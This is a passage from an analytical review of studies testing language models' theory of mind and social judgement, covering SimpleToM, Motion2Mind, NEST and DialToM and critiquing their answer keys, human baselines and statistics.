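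On tests of social judgement, the correct answer is often the advice a sensible manager or magazine columnist would give. A model trained on a lot of such advice could score well without considering the particular people involved. Mittelstädt and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate how effective each option was. Claude's ratings correlated with the consultants' at 0.87, and Gemini's, the lowest, at 0.78. The researchers point out that a high score means agreement with Western experts. Asking for a mediator might be the worst option in a workplace where bringing in a third person would humiliate a colleague.

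One reply is that conventional advice became conventional because it is usually good. Tests of this kind also predict how well people do their jobs. But that evidence comes from people, who have to act on their judgement in meetings and arguments, and Mittelstädt and his co-authors caution that it may not apply to chatbots.

On the faux pas test, an answer key based on convention can also count against a model. Most readers assume that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new, because friends don't usually insult a new purchase on purpose. GPT-4 lost credit because its answer didn't make this assumption. That answer was less useful than the conventional one, but it wasn't a failure to understand Lisa.

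The models also led on the STEU, whose answer key relies less on popular opinion because it follows from a theory of what causes each emotion. However, the models' training data probably included material about that theory. Target scoring would be a better check, but none of these five studies used it.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Someone who understands that a friend is unaware of something can usually predict what the friend will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is true of models. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is aware of the mould, and the second is whether she'll pay or report it. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. It was, because she couldn't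 see inside the can.

Language models wrote 3,600 stories of this kind, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers unanimously approved. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50% on average. The paper has grown since 2024 and now covers 21 models, five of which are in the table.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
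| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All five models nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know. But GPT-5 predicted her behaviour correctly in fewer than two thirds of the stories, and judged it correctly in well under half. Guessing would score about 50%, so it can't explain the low judgement scores. The models were judging Mary as though she had the information they had been given.

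GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows the mistake. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to think step by step, it reasoned that the snake was dangerous, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

The vagueness of the word "reasonable" doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the question on three models, and none scored above 30% on any version. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it, so most of its errors evidently came from not applying what it could already infer. GPT-4o improved too, but only to 42.2%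 on judging.

Many false-belief tests miss this weakness, as would any test with only the first question. In practice, users rarely ask an assistant what somebody else knows. Gu and her co-authors imagine an assistant that has read about contaminated burgers at a restaurant where its user, an athlete, often eats. If it assumes he has read the same reports, it won't warn him.

The researchers report that people were more consistent across the three questions. This is plausible, but the way they chose the stories favours people. They kept a story only if all three checkers agreed on what the character would do with and without the hidden information, which removed any story that people found confusing.

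Newer models don't always do better on this test. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by only 1.4 points on predicting behaviour, and o1-preview scored 84.1%, while the full o1 model that followed it scored 58.8%. The newest model in any of the studies in this section is GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so we can't be sure from their results how the leading models of late 2026 would do. On some older tests, such as BigToM, scores had already risen steeply by early 2025.

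### The same score with different mistakes

Two test-takers with the same total score may have answered different items correctly. If the same items are hard for a model and for people, that is some evidence that the model uses the same information in the text as people do. Schlegel and colleagues compared people's and models' success on 105 items and found a correlation of 0.46. Item difficulty for people therefore accounts for about a fifth (0.46 squared) of the variation in item difficulty for the models.

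Mittelstädt and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.46, but on only 24 choices, so it is much less certain. In one situation, only 26% of the applicants identified the best option, while the chatbots did so in 90% of their runs. In another, 59% of the applicants chose correctly, but the chatbots did so in none of their 50 runs. The five chatbots came from different companies, but they may have made the same mistake because they learned from similar text. It's also possible that the chatbots were right and the consultants' answer key was wrong.

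Trott and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. Their stories follow the usual pattern, in which one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, which vary whether the first character sees the move, the order in which the text mentions the locations, and whether the last sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". They measured how much more likely each model was to continue with "box" than with "basket".

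Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models, which were fairly small, averaged 56.4%, not far above chance, so most of them showed little ability that could be compared with people's. The researchers also checked how closely each model's preferences followed the proportion of people who chose each location. The closest model accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers. Even a perfect model of human behaviour would score below 100% on this measure, because 613 people shared 192 passages, and proportions based on about three people per passage are very rough.

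Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks", perhaps because people tend to say "John thinks" when they suspect that John is wrong. The size of this effect in people was within the models' range, so people could in principle have learned the bias from language alone. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's, and it still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the models' preferences.

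## Reading body language in video: the Motion2Mind study

If a writer mentions that a woman rubbed her neck, the gesture probably matters. On video she also blinks, shifts her weight and picks up a cup, and the viewer has to decide which of these movements mean anything. Motion2Mind, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in November 2025, tests noticing a movement separately from interpreting it. Its comparison between trained and untrained people is less reliable than it looks.

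### From sitcom to test item

The four-second clips come from films, sitcoms such as *Friends* and *The Office*, and reality shows such as *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. Lee and colleagues took up to 40 clips from each video and prompted an AI model to describe the visible actions, one body part at a time. Software then matched the descriptions to entries in *The Dictionary of Body Language* (2018) by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent.

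The team removed clips with rapid cuts or hard-to-see people, then manually checked about a quarter of the material. Only 35% of that sample passed, so the automatic steps were unreliable on their own. Agreement between checkers was fairly strong (Cohen's kappa of 0.79) on 100 items that more than one person reviewed. The finished test has 1,022 items.

The researchers' version of the dictionary lists 407 cues, from dilated pupils to tapping feet, with an average of five possible meanings each. Human annotators chose each cue's meaning in its scene, or labelled the cue "invalid" if they saw no distinct psychological meaning, as with one person who was simply sitting forward. The answer key therefore combines a published reference work with the annotators' judgement. It can't draw on reports from the people in the clips, some of whom are fictional sitcom characters.

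### Noticing, knowing, explaining and predicting

Motion2Mind has separate questions for noticing a gesture and interpreting it, although people usually do both at once. In an invented scene, Dana rubs her neck while her flatmate asks whether she has paid the rent.

| Stage | Question about Dana | Material provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Which of these actions does she perform? | The clip |
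| Knowledge | What does rubbing the neck usually mean? | No scene |
| Explanation | What does it mean here, if anything? | The clip and the script |
| Prediction | What is the next line? | The script, with that line missing |

The wrong options in the Explanation stage come from the dictionary's other meanings for the same cue. A test-taker who picks "doubt" when the answer key has "stress" gets no credit, even though the dictionary might list both for that gesture.

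Someone can fail one stage and still pass the next. A viewer who never saw Dana's hand move could guess from the dialogue that she was stressed. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that models do this. When they cut the number of still frames a model received from 32 to as few as four, accuracy fell less on Explanation than on Detection. They attributed the difference to the script. An Explanation score therefore measures how well someone reads a whole scene, of which body language is only one part.

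### Who the experts were

The paper's main text describes the four experts as psychologists with counselling certificates, but its appendix describes them as PhD candidates in clinical psychology who routinely interpret nonverbal behaviour in their training and research. The appendix describes the five non-experts only as "outside clinical psychology", which could include a social psychologist who studies gestures.

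Both descriptions could be true if the PhD candidates already held counselling certificates. But readers of the main text will probably picture working counsellors, while the appendix suggests people still in training, like the Stockholm trainees. Neither description includes how many clients the experts had seen.

According to the appendix, the experts were also fluent in English, whereas the non-experts had enough English for the task. This difference could affect scores on a test made from English-language comedies. All nine people answered the same 50 items and earned at least $15 an hour.

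### The scores at each stage

The model in the table is o1, the OpenAI reasoning model released in 2024.

| Stage | Experts | Non-experts | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 89% | 92% | 45% |
| Explanation | 81.3% | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| Prediction | 90% | 83.3% | 95.7% |

The widest gap between people and models is in Detection, where people picked out the right action about nine times in ten and o1, the best model at this stage, did so less than half the time. Training made no visible difference to people's accuracy, which makes sense because seeing a woman touch her neck doesn't require expertise in psychology. Lee and colleagues found practically no correlation between a person's size on screen and a model's accuracy, so the models' errors don't seem to come from people appearing too small in the frame.

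Detection also has a yes-or-no version, in which models judge whether a named cue appears. InternVL3-2B, a small open-weight model, scored 95.6% on it, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to answer "appears" rather than to an ability to spot cues. On the same version, o1 missed some obvious cues, including a smile.

On Prediction, o1 beat both groups of people, but it is very unlikely to have done so by reading body language, since it had failed to identify most of the actions. The dialogue alone often makes the next line easy to guess. Transcripts of *Friends* and *The Office* are also widely available online, so a model's training data may include some of the missing lines.

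Models also beat the experts at the Knowledge stage, which involved matching cues to dictionary meanings without any scene. In a true-or-false version of this task, a Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 billion parameters judged 88.4% of the pairs correctly. Models are evidently better at recalling the dictionary meaning of a cue, such as crossed arms, than at determining whether that meaning applies to a particular person.

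The experts led the non-experts by 12 points on Explanation and by almost 7 on Prediction, but not on Detection. Clinical training could produce that pattern, because it teaches people to interpret behaviour and has little to do with spotting it. Better English could also produce it, since Explanation and Prediction, unlike Detection, come with a script.

### Reweighting the Explanation scores

Non-experts beat o1 on Explanation by 6.8 points overall, entirely because they were better at recognising when a movement meant nothing. On these invalid cues, they scored 73.3% and o1 scored 50.6%. On valid cues, o1 scored slightly higher, with 64.9% to the non-experts' 63.3%.

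The size of that advantage in the total depends on how many items of each type the test contains. If v is the share of valid items, then:

total = v × (score on valid cues) + (1 − v) × (score on invalid cues)

Rearranging this gives the share that a published total implies:

v = (total − invalid score) / (valid score − invalid score)

For o1, v is (62.5 − 50.6) / (64.9 − 50.6), or about 0.83, and the Qwen models' totals imply values between 0.83 and 0.86. For the non-experts, v is (69.3 − 73.3) / (63.3 − 73.3), or 0.40, and the experts' total implies an even split between valid and invalid cues. The models therefore took a test made up mostly of valid cues, while people took one with a much larger share of invalid cues, on which they did best.

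The last two columns below are recalculations from the published scores, and Lee and colleagues don't report them.

| | Valid cues | Invalid cues | Published total | Implied share of valid items | Total with 83% valid items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | about 76% | about 87% | 81.3% | 50% | about 78% |
| Non-experts | 63.3% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 40% | about 65% |
| o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% | 62.5% | 83% | 62.5% |

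With the mix of items the models were given, the non-experts' lead over o1 shrinks from 6.8 points to about 2.5. With an even split of items, it would grow to more than 10 points. The experts stay well ahead in both cases.

It isn't obvious what mix of cues with and without psychological meaning is right. Most everyday movements probably reveal little about a person's state of mind, so if five out of six cues in a test have a psychological meaning, people who see meaning everywhere may score too high. But a test mostly of scratches and yawns would barely measure whether someone can recognise distress. It is safest to report the scores for the two kinds of cue separately, as Lee and colleagues do, and to pay less attention to the total.

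### Fifty items and some odd figures

If all nine people answered the same 50 items, the share of valid items should be the same for both groups, but the published scores imply 50% for one group and 40% for the other.

The non-experts' total of 69.3% also doesn't fit the number of answers. Five people answering 50 items each would give 250 answers, of which 173 correct would be 69.2% and 174 would be 69.6%. All three non-expert figures would fit if the researchers had counted only 150 answers, as many as three people would give, with 38 right out of 60 on valid cues, 66 out of 90 on invalid cues and 104 out of 150 in total. A smaller set of Explanation items could produce the same percentages, so this doesn't establish that two people's answers are missing.

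Other entries are also inconsistent. The total for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash doesn't match its scores on valid and invalid cues. The main text credits Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model with 65.5% on Explanation when it used an added theory-of-mind method, but the appendix gives 65.5% as its score on valid cues alone, without any such method. These look like slips in preparing the paper. None of them could explain the wide gap on Detection, but they are a good reason not to rely much on differences of two or three points.

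The small number of items is a bigger limitation. By the usual standard-error formula, a score of about 70% on 50 items has a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 13 points. The non-experts' 69.3% could reflect a long-run score anywhere from about 56% to 82%, a range that includes both o1's score and the experts' score. The experts' margin is about 11 points, which still leaves them ahead of o1.

For valid cues alone, people's scores are based on only 20 to 25 items if the implied shares are right, and the margin of error grows to about 20 points. Non-experts and o1 scored nearly the same on those cues, but either could be clearly better. The non-experts' lead on invalid cues is more certain because it is so large. Given the uncertainty in both scores, that lead could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points.

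These margins of error account only for the choice of items. Each group is so small that one unusually perceptive PhD candidate would noticeably raise the expert average. A paired comparison would give a more precise estimate of the 12-point expert lead on these clips.

### Seeing meaning in a man who is only sitting forward

o1 interpreted the person's sitting forward as intended to express empathy. Lee and colleagues found that models over-interpreted in this way far more often than they called a meaningful cue invalid, even though most items contained meaningful cues and so gave little opportunity for over-interpretation.

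Most models scored 30 to 40 points lower on invalid cues than on valid ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, scored 65.5% on valid cues and 30.0% on invalid ones. The gap for o1 was only about 14 points, which made it one of the more cautious models. Small models also often correctly identified a cue as meaningful but chose the wrong meaning.

The researchers tried four published methods for improving models' theory of mind. The most useful, which asks the model to take a character's perspective before it answers, raised the large Qwen model's score on invalid cues from 30% to 40%. Another method lowered a smaller Qwen model's score from 29.6% to 3.3%, so that model found a meaning in nearly every meaningless movement. Making a model think harder about mental states may well also lead it to find more of them.

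The same habit may also appear in the true-or-false Knowledge task, which tests the psychological meanings of gestures. Its table gives each model's precision (the share of accepted meanings that were correct) and recall (the share of correct meanings that the model accepted). The two columns appear to be swapped, because the accuracy figures for all six models fit only when they are switched back. If so, the smallest Qwen model accepted 97% of the correct meanings and about 84% of the incorrect ones.

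People may have done better on invalid cues because they are slower to see meaning in any movement, not because they are better at telling meaningful movements from meaningless ones. Someone who answered "invalid" every time would score 17% on the models' mix of items but 50% to 60% on the mix that the human totals imply. The non-experts can't have answered "invalid" every time, because they got 63.3% of the valid cues right, but a milder tendency to do so would still have helped them. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often people called valid cues invalid.

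The experts' lead over the non-experts is harder to explain this way. Experts scored about 13 points higher on both types of cue, but a greater readiness to answer "invalid" would have raised one score and lowered the other.

People also over-interpret body language. Many innocent travellers look nervous, and Brennen and Magnussen describe a fairly realistic border-crossing study in which paying attention to nervousness and other behaviour made people worse than chance at picking out "smugglers".

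All of this assumes the "invalid" labels are right. Counselling courses often teach students to lean forward to show a client they are listening, so o1's answer about empathy wasn't absurd. The annotators judged that it didn't apply in that scene. They may well have been right, but another group could have decided differently.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) avoids relying on that judgement. It uses silent animations of two triangles that psychologists developed to test people. In some clips the triangles seem to respond to each other's thoughts, in others one chases or follows the other, and in the rest they drift independently. A model that describes a drifting triangle as frightened is over-interpreting, because the clip's makers put no interaction in it. The disadvantage is that triangles can't show human gestures such as rubbing the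 neck. Each model also sees the animation as a single composite picture, so it has to reconstruct the movement.

### Does body language have a dictionary?

Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, argue that the idea of a body "language" is mistaken. A word such as "dog" means roughly the same thing wherever it appears, but what a scowl means depends on the situation. If you ask a friend what the weather is like and she scowls, she may mean that it's awful, or that it's so obviously awful that you shouldn't have asked. She may also have more important things on her mind, or still be angry about yesterday's argument.

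They make the same point about a person who smiles, holds your gaze, comes close and touches you. You may be right to conclude that this person likes you if you are on a date, but not if you are buying a used car. They think there is no fixed set of rules for decoding such behaviour, and they call the books and seminars that promise one "snake oil". They accept that people who comment on body language are sometimes right, but find the commentators' claims oversimplified and usually made in hindsight.

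This criticism applies fully to the Knowledge stage, where the task is to give a gesture's meaning without a scene. A high score on this stage shows familiarity with Navarro's book. The criticism applies less to Explanation, because the dictionary lists several meanings per cue and the annotators chose among them in context. Lee and colleagues describe the dictionary as a proxy and acknowledge that the definitions are debated and that meanings vary between cultures.

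But the context can only help an annotator choose from the meanings on the list. If someone is scowling because of yesterday's argument, no dictionary entry for scowling will mention the argument. The closest label might be "annoyance", which is correct but leaves out the reason, which a friend would most want to know.

The researchers checked the dictionary's quality by comparing its cues with those in earlier works on nonverbal behaviour, and they found considerable overlap. One of these works was Julius Fast's popular 1970 book *Body Language*, which Patterson and colleagues identify as the start of the public's fascination with the subject. The overlap shows that other writers have noticed the same gestures, but it isn't evidence that the meanings given to them are accurate, because people who write body-language books read each other's work.

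Some of the meanings in the benchmark's labels are doubtful. One is "confidence in telling the truth", although there is no reliable nonverbal sign of lying. Even the weak published evidence for such signs may be worth little. Brennen and Magnussen cite simulations in which Timothy Luke found that selective reporting and small samples could have produced the existing literature on signs of deception even if every sign were useless.

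In one Motion2Mind clip, a man's toes point upwards. The answer key labels this as joyful anticipation, while o1's answer was that he wanted to get away. It's hard to say how to determine which is right, though if he is a character in a comedy, the director might be the best authority on what he is meant to be feeling.

The dictionary could also work better on this benchmark than elsewhere because actors move so that an audience will understand them. If viewers expect a stressed character to rub his neck, an actor playing stress has good reason to do it. A list of conventional meanings might then be fairly accurate for sitcoms and still mislead someone watching strangers on a train.

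### Insight or shared convention

The experts may have scored higher because they understood the characters better, or only because they and the annotators had learned the same conventions about what gestures mean.

The results at the Knowledge stage count against the simplest version of the second explanation, that the experts knew the dictionary or books like it. The experts didn't know the dictionary meanings especially well. The models matched cues to those meanings better than the experts did but were still far behind them on Explanation, so knowing the meanings wasn't enough.

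A less direct form of convention is harder to rule out. Psychologists and annotators might share intuitions about when to interpret a movement and which interpretations sound reasonable. Even if those intuitions were wrong, sharing them would raise the experts' scores on both valid and invalid cues, as happened here.

A fairer test would take its answers from the people who made the movements. Tohoku University's *Friend or Foe?* (2026) did something close to this. Researchers used motion capture to record 80 performers from Japan and Taiwan, who had to convey friendliness or hostility to an imaginary alien with no knowledge of human culture. The correct answer for each of the 160 clips was what the performer had meant to convey. Then 77 viewers from Japan, Taiwan and China judged every clip.

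Taiwanese performers tended to show hostility with large, forceful movements, which viewers from Taiwan, Japan and China all understood easily. Japanese performers' hostile movements were much smaller and more controlled. Japanese viewers recognised these 76% of the time, Taiwanese viewers 69% and Chinese viewers 65%. Even with an alien as the audience, the performers seem to have relied on habits that people from their own country could read best.

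Shared convention and insight can therefore go together. The Japanese viewers presumably did better because they knew the local conventions, which made them more accurate about what the performers meant. The same could be true of Motion2Mind's experts, as long as the people on screen follow the conventions the experts know. We shouldn't expect the skill to carry over to a client who grew up with different conventions.

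Tohoku University also reports results for an AI system that classifies movement from body positions. It was right 69% of the time, but its judgements correlated at only 0.26 with those of the human viewers, while the judgements of viewers from the three places correlated with one another at more than 0.79. The system tended to classify a person standing still with tightly crossed arms as harmless, whereas people saw hostility. It was a specialised network, not a language model with general knowledge, so it had not been trained on written explanations of what crossed arms mean.

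At most, the Motion2Mind scores show that the trained group agreed with the annotators more often than the untrained group did. This isn't yet evidence that counsellors read body language better than other people, but it is a good reason to study the question further, ideally with real clients who can say what they were feeling.

### Later models and later tests

The models Lee and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations before the leading systems of late 2026. The models' 45% on Detection in particular may be out of date, because video processing has changed a great deal since then. Newer studies have used different material, so they can't show exactly how much of the gap has closed, but they help separate models' trouble seeing from their trouble interpreting.

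Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, used written descriptions of nonverbal replies instead of video. In an invented example, someone asks a colleague whether she is coming to the pub, and she points at the stack of unmarked essays on her desk. Models' accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower than when the reply was verbal, such as "I have a lot of marking to do." Errors in visual perception can't explain the gap, because the text states what the colleague did.

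Eo and Lim tested 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions with five options. The 60-point figure is the largest drop, not the typical one. Worked examples in the prompt helped, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out what the task required. The human baseline came from six undergraduates and included no trained group.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents NEST, a video benchmark of 1,208 clips in which young children interact with adults and with each other. The clips last about 12 seconds and mostly show ordinary life at home. The questions are about what is visible, such as who is looking at whom, what a child does between two given seconds, and how an adult responds. Answering them doesn't require a dictionary of gestures. The table gives results for the publicly available part of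 the benchmark.

| Type of question | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context (age, place, main activity) | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Behaviour (gaze, actions at a given time) | 92.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Interaction (causes, responses) | 86.5% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Both models did at least as well as people on the general setting but much worse on who did what. Models have the most difficulty with quick movements. On questions about what someone did at a given time, the typical model was right about 44% of the time when the action lasted less than a second, and about 60% when it lasted five seconds or more. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the models receive too few frames of a fast movement. Many of the cues in Motion2Mind's four-second clips are just as brief.

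The human scores in this table come from five expert raters who already knew the questions and tasks and answered only a sample of the items. The scores serve as an expert ceiling and don't measure how well an untrained viewer would do. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper model in its family, and Google's entry was the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the strongest commercial models might score higher.

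NEST also contains a control for over-interpretation. In about a fifth of its clips, nobody reacts to anyone, for example when a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere. In the other clips, models recognised on average only 54% to 57% of the reactions between an adult and a child, and about 40% of those between two adults or two children. If models always saw meaning where there was none, they should have caught nearly all of these reactions and also reported reactions in the clips that had none.

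This doesn't contradict the Motion2Mind result, because the questions are different. Huynh and colleagues asked whether a visible response occurred, whereas Motion2Mind presents a movement and a list of psychological meanings for it. A model could easily miss a child glancing up at her father, yet choose "seeking reassurance" when a multiple-choice question offers it as the reason for the glance.

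## Reading counselling and persuasion dialogues: the DialToM study

Counsellors work mostly with words, so a transcript is closer to what they deal with every day than a four-second sitcom clip. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real transcripts of counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Three untrained crowd workers scored at about chance on questions where leading models scored above 90%. On a different task, a licensed counsellor answered every question correctly, while most models scored below chance.

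Both human scores are weaker evidence than they look. They also come from different tasks, so the study can't compare experts with non-experts.

### Two tasks from one conversation

The transcripts come from three existing collections. AnnoMI has 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out clients' own reasons to change. ESConv has 1,300 chats in which one person supports another in distress, and PersuasionForGood has 1,017 chats in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The researchers cut these into passages of about 200 words. For each passage, they wanted to know six things about the client, or the equivalent person in the other chats: what the person believes, wants, intends, feels and knows, and how far they trust the other speaker.

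In the inference task, the test-taker reads a passage and chooses one of four descriptions of a speaker's mental state. In one passage, a young client says alcohol "ties in with the whole belonging thing" and expects it to play a very small role in a future that includes law school. The options for what the client feels are indifference to drinking, excitement about it, anxiety about not drinking with friends, and the correct answer, determination to cut down because of long-term goals.

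The forecasting task reverses this. The test-taker doesn't see the earlier dialogue, only a profile of the six states, and has to choose the most plausible continuation. One profile describes a client who thinks drinking is risky but hard to avoid socially, wants to fit in at parties, feels torn between friends and family, and trusts the counsellor. The four options are short exchanges:

| Option | What the speakers discuss |
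| --- | --- |
| A | Whether alcohol makes it easier to be with friends, or whether friends would like the client less without it |
| B | Whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no |
| C | How the client feels in situations without alcohol |
| D | What the client and friends enjoy doing without alcohol |

The correct answer is A, because that is what the two people went on to say, but B seems to fit the profile at least as well.

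### GPT-4o's options and the people who checked them

For the inference task, GPT-4o read each passage, took the client's point of view and wrote four statements about each state. It was prompted to put its most accurate answer first and to make the other three "wrong but confusion inducing". The answer key is therefore GPT-4o's interpretation of the client, which human checkers could reject but which nobody confirmed with the clients.

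The answer key for the forecasting task has a firmer basis, since the correct option is a record of what happened. But GPT-4o wrote the profile and all three distractors. It could see the dialogue when it wrote the distractors, and it wrote them to match its own wrong descriptions of the client's mental state.

The researchers then had 22 workers from Baidu's crowdsourcing platform check a sample of the items. Yadav and colleagues call them "professional verifiers", which refers to their work checking data, not to any training in counselling. The Dawid-Skene algorithm combined their judgements, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be more reliable. Agreement in the table is measured with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

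| Task | Items checked | Items kept | Items discarded | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 1,200 | 999 | 201 (17%) | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Forecasting | 1,000 | 523 | 477 (48%) | 0.45 to 0.68 |

The losses were heaviest in counselling, where 264 of the 400 forecasting items failed. The researchers attribute this to distractors that they deliberately made similar to the correct answer. That may be part of the reason, but the checkers had most trouble with the real continuations, where agreement scores were between 0.24 and 0.37, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the distractors. The checkers could see the earlier dialogue, so they evidently found that real people often don't say what would logically come next.

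### A non-expert baseline at chance

Three non-experts from Baidu's platform answered each of 900 inference questions, 300 from each type of conversation. The table shows the range of their scores, and of some of the models' scores, across the three types. Random guessing gives 25% on every task.

| Test-taker | Inference | Forecasting | Forecasting, easier distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
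| Non-experts | 24–32% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% | 68–95% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% | 62–95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% | 62–93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% | 64–91% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 61–74% | 5–8% | 66–86% |

The non-experts scored 32% on counselling and 24% on both emotional support and persuasion. Yadav and colleagues suggest that untrained people miss the subtle language of specialised conversations, and that crowd workers suffer from fatigue and information overload. They therefore don't take the scores as proof that the models are superhuman. They estimate that each question needs at least two minutes of concentration. At that rate, anyone who answered all 900 would have needed 30 hours, and some people's attention probably slipped.

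But the workers had already shown they could do the task by scoring at least 80% on a qualifying test that replicated it. Although the paper doesn't give the test's length, only about one guesser in 2,400 would pass a test with ten questions. Mere lapses of attention wouldn't explain the workers' low overall score. Someone who gets 80% when concentrating and guesses the rest of the time would have to concentrate on only about 3% of the questions to average 27%, as the workers did.

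The checkers' results also count against the idea that the questions were too subtle for untrained people. The checkers had no reported training in counselling either, yet they agreed strongly about which inference items were sound. Their job was easier, though, because they apparently knew the intended answer and only had to confirm it. They might also have approved items out of habit, although they rejected nearly half of the forecasting items.

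The published examples are straightforward. In one, two people who have two dollars each agree to give one dollar each to Save the Children. The question is what one of them intends to do. The wrong answers are to give both dollars, to put off deciding, and to keep all the money. It's hard to see how three qualified readers could do no better than chance on questions like this, unless the published examples are much easier than the rest.

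In another part of the study, nine untrained workers from Mechanical Turk, all from English-speaking countries, described in their own words what the client believed, felt or intended in 300 passages. Yadav and colleagues used these descriptions as the "gold" reference for judging what the models wrote. It would be odd if some non-experts could describe a client's state well enough to serve as the reference, while others couldn't recognise it among four options.

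Results from a similar test also make the low score suspicious. For *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave three graduate students in computer science questions about persuasion dialogues. The students scored between 78% and 100%, depending on the type of question. On the four-option questions about the beliefs and intentions of the person being persuaded, they scored 88% and 95%. Language models had written those dialogues, which were probably tidier than real chats, and graduate students may be more careful than crowd workers. But these differences would need to have a very large effect to explain a drop from about 90% to 24%.

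### Wrong in the same way

The workers mostly chose the same options as one another, whereas guessing would usually have led them to different ones. At least two of the three were wrong on 657 questions. Those questions drew 1,897 wrong answers in total, so all three workers were wrong on 583 of them.

Yadav and colleagues measured how these wrong answers were spread over the three distractors, on a scale where 0 means that everyone who was wrong chose the same one and 1 means an even split. The average was 0.08, which implies that at least 85% of the wrong answers were on questions where everyone who was wrong chose the same distractor. Three people picking distractors at random would all pick the same one only a ninth of the time. The published figures also imply that all three workers gave the same answer, right or wrong, to roughly three quarters of the 900 questions.

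The researchers conclude that the distractors worked as intended, drawing people to one particular wrong answer. That makes fatigue a weak explanation, since tired people tend to make different mistakes from one another. But the distractors would have to be strange to fool three qualified people at once on most questions and hardly ever fool DeepSeek V3.

A clerical error could produce the same pattern. Suppose the workers mostly chose sensible answers, but the options on their screens were in a different order from those in the answer key. They would agree with one another and score about 25%, and their choices would be spread fairly evenly over A, B, C and D, as the actual choices were. With 300 questions per type of conversation, a complete mix-up would usually give scores between 20% and 30%. That fits the two scores of 24% but not the 32%, so any mix-up was probably partial. Alternatively,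 the workers may not have answered independently. For example, they may have shared answers or pasted the questions into the same weak chatbot.

The published totals can't show which explanation is right. Someone with the raw answers could probably find out in an hour by reading 20 of the questions that all three workers got "wrong". Until then, it's safest to treat this as a failed baseline. The high model scores still show the models usually agree with GPT-4o and the checkers about what a client thinks or feels, but they don't show that models do this better than untrained people.

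### Two experts and twenty items

Yadav and colleagues didn't give the forecasting task to non-experts, because they thought it too demanding for typical crowd workers. To show that the items were solvable, they recruited a licensed counsellor who specialises in motivational interviewing to answer 20 of them. They chose these items, all from counselling sessions, to range from easy to hard for models. One of the paper's authors, who has long experience of assessing such sessions, then answered the same items without seeing the correct answers or the models' choices.

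The counsellor got all 20 right and the co-author got 16. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 80%.

For the counsellor's perfect score, the exact 95% interval starts at the accuracy L for which such a score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

L²⁰ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.832

| Test-taker | Correct | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counsellor | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| Co-author | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
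| Gemini 3 Pro, all counselling items | 113 of 136 | 76% to 89% |

The two experts' scores aren't clearly different either. The counsellor made no mistakes and the co-author made four, so they differed on four items, all in the counsellor's favour. If the two were equally good, each of those items would have been equally likely to favour either of them. The chance that all four would favour the same person is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold.

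These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having few items. Another counsellor might do much worse, and nobody with training answered the emotional support or persuasion items. A specialist on the team missed a fifth of the items, although Yadav and colleagues describe them as "completely unambiguous" to specialists. As far as the paper shows, the items had already passed a check that eliminated two thirds of the counselling items.

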